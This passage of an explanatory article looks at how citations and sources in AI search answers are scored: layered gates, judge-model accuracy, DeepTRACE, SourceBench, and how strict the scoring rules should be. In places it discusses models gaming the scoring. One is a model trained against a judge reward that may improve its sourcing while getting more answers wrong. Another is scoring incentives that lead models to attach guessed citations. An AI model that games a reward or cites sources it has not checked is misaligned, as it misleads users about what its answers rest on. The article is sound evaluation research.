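| 3. Independence | Have support that traces back to at least two separate origins | 85 (33.2%) |
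| 4. Conflict | Acknowledge any disagreement between the sources | 32 (12.5%) |
| 5. Scope or attribution | If the sources agree, claim neither more nor less than they support. If they disagree, make clear which source holds which view | 27 (10.5%), with layer 6 |
| 6. Judgement | If the sources disagree, weigh their authority, date and consistency | Included above |
| All passed | | 85 (33.2%) |

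A third of the answers failed because their sources shared an origin, like the two local news sites in the Harrow Bridge example.

But the order of the layers matters. An answer that rests on one excellent source stops at layer 2, however well it handles everything else. If all the search results trace back to one origin, no honest answer can get past layer 3. These limits may be reasonable for a disputed claim, but they are too strict for a claim that a single official record settles.

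To check whether a model can apply the test, Zhao and colleagues built 1,160 cases by rewriting answers and, when needed, adding documents to the search results. The model, acting as judge, had to give the exact score for each case. They also trained two small models as judges.

| Judge | Exact score found | Tokens per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.6% | 13,437 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 83.9% | 2,105 |
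| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.3% | 2,121 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 76.0% | 6,939 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 59.6% | 1,238 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 50.1% | 7,078 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.3% | 3,725 |

More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B worse at the task. The trained models did nearly as well as the best judge while producing about a sixth as much output, but they may do less well on ordinary answers because their training cases were built the same way as the test cases.

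The researchers then used the trained 4-billion-parameter judge as the reward for training another small model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote answers from fixed search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the model's answers to 512 questions, and the average rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after. Much of the gain came from learning to cite at all, since the number of answers that failed layer 1 fell from 186 to 20. The number that passed every layer rose from 25 to 50, which is still under 10% of the answers. Neither the reward nor the final scoring measured whether the answers were correct, so the model could have improved its sourcing while getting more answers wrong.

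### One-sided answers and weak sources

An answer can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose someone asks whether the council should replace the Harrow Bridge, and the answer cites only residents who oppose the plan. The sources may fully support every claim, so checking each claim individually won't reveal that the answer omits other views.

*DeepTRACE*, an audit method presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, includes one-sidedness and overconfidence among its eight measures. Search engines that write answers and deep research agents both frequently gave one-sided answers to debate questions. The deep research agents were less overconfident and could cite very thoroughly, but were still highly one-sided. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The systems tested included GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are now old, so the results are mainly useful as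 evidence that thorough citation and balance are separate qualities.

Source quality is easier to score, but averaging can hide weaknesses there too. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to rate 3,996 web pages returned by 12 systems for 100 questions. The judge scored each page from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout and three aspects of accountability: the owner, the author and the reputation of the site. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to relevance, accuracy and neutrality.

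GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, although its sources scored lower for relevance than ordinary Google results (3.92 against 3.95). Gensee, an AI search tool whose developer employs one of the paper's authors, came third with 81.8. It had the highest relevance score but the second-lowest score for author accountability. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within about half a point of Gensee. Jin and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's on only 45 pages, so such small gaps shouldn't decide a ranking.

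GPT-5's first place on SourceBench fits the CITETRACE finding that it cited few unsuitable sources. But SourceBench doesn't compare the cited pages with the answer, so it can't detect the distortion that Seo and colleagues found in 42.3% of GPT-5's citations.

### What strict scoring costs

Each extra check in a gate gives the judge another chance to reject a good claim. Suppose a claim has to pass five checks, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good claims on each, independently of the others. Only 77% of perfectly sourced claims would pass, although their average score across the checks would still be 95%. The loss is much larger with a weak judge such as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected 47% of supported citations in Leung and colleagues' test. A gate that used it could pass only about half of the supported citations.

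In CiteVQA, the judge and human experts gave similar average marks on 200 samples. This does not show that the judge is accurate enough to decide which answers pass, because the pass mark of 4 applies to each answer separately, and two graders with the same average can disagree about which answers reach it.

Failing a whole answer for a single error also favours short answers, as in FACTS Grounding. In CITETRACE, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar failure rates per citation, but Haiku averaged 5.3 scored citations per answer and Sonnet 12.7. As a result, 71.3% of Haiku's answers and 89.5% of Sonnet's contained at least one failure.

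A pass-or-fail rule gives partial support the same failing score as a contradiction. In an analysis of 234 answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, an early open model, *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) found that 24.8% cited evidence that partly supported the answer and 10.7% cited evidence that contradicted it. Giving half marks for partial support would separate the two, but it would also reward a model for citing a page that only comes close to supporting the claim. Splitting the claim into parts is usually better, because the supported part can then pass and the rest can fail.

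Strict scoring is also expensive, because a person or model has to read the evidence for every check. At the rates in Zhao and colleagues' test, 100,000 judgements would take about 1.3 billion output tokens from GLM-5.3-Flash and about 210 million from the trained Qwen3-4B. An evaluator can save money by running the cheapest checks first and stopping at the first failure. For example, a program can reject an address that doesn't exist before any judge reads a page. But the evaluator then doesn't learn whether the claim would have failed the later checks too, which a developer trying to fix the system would want to know.

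Whether requiring an answer to pass every check encourages models to abstain depends on the penalty for failing. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* suggests that scoring that rewards confident answers over "I don't know" also encourages wrong citations. If a failed answer and an abstention both score zero, models still have an incentive to guess.

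If failures lose points, a strict gate can make a model abstain too often. Suppose a model has a 63% chance of giving a right answer with a good citation, a 27% chance of a right answer with a bad one, and a 10% chance of a wrong answer. If a pass earns one point and any failure loses two, answering scores 0.63 − 2 × 0.37 = −0.11 on average. The model does better to abstain and score zero, even though its answer would be right 90% of the time. If only wrong answers lose points, the average rises to 0.63 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.43, so the model would answer, but it would lose nothing by attaching a guessed citation. A smaller penalty for bad citations, such as half a point, would discourage guessing and still leave the average at about 0.30. Nobody appears to have measured how often models abstain under different versions of such a rule.
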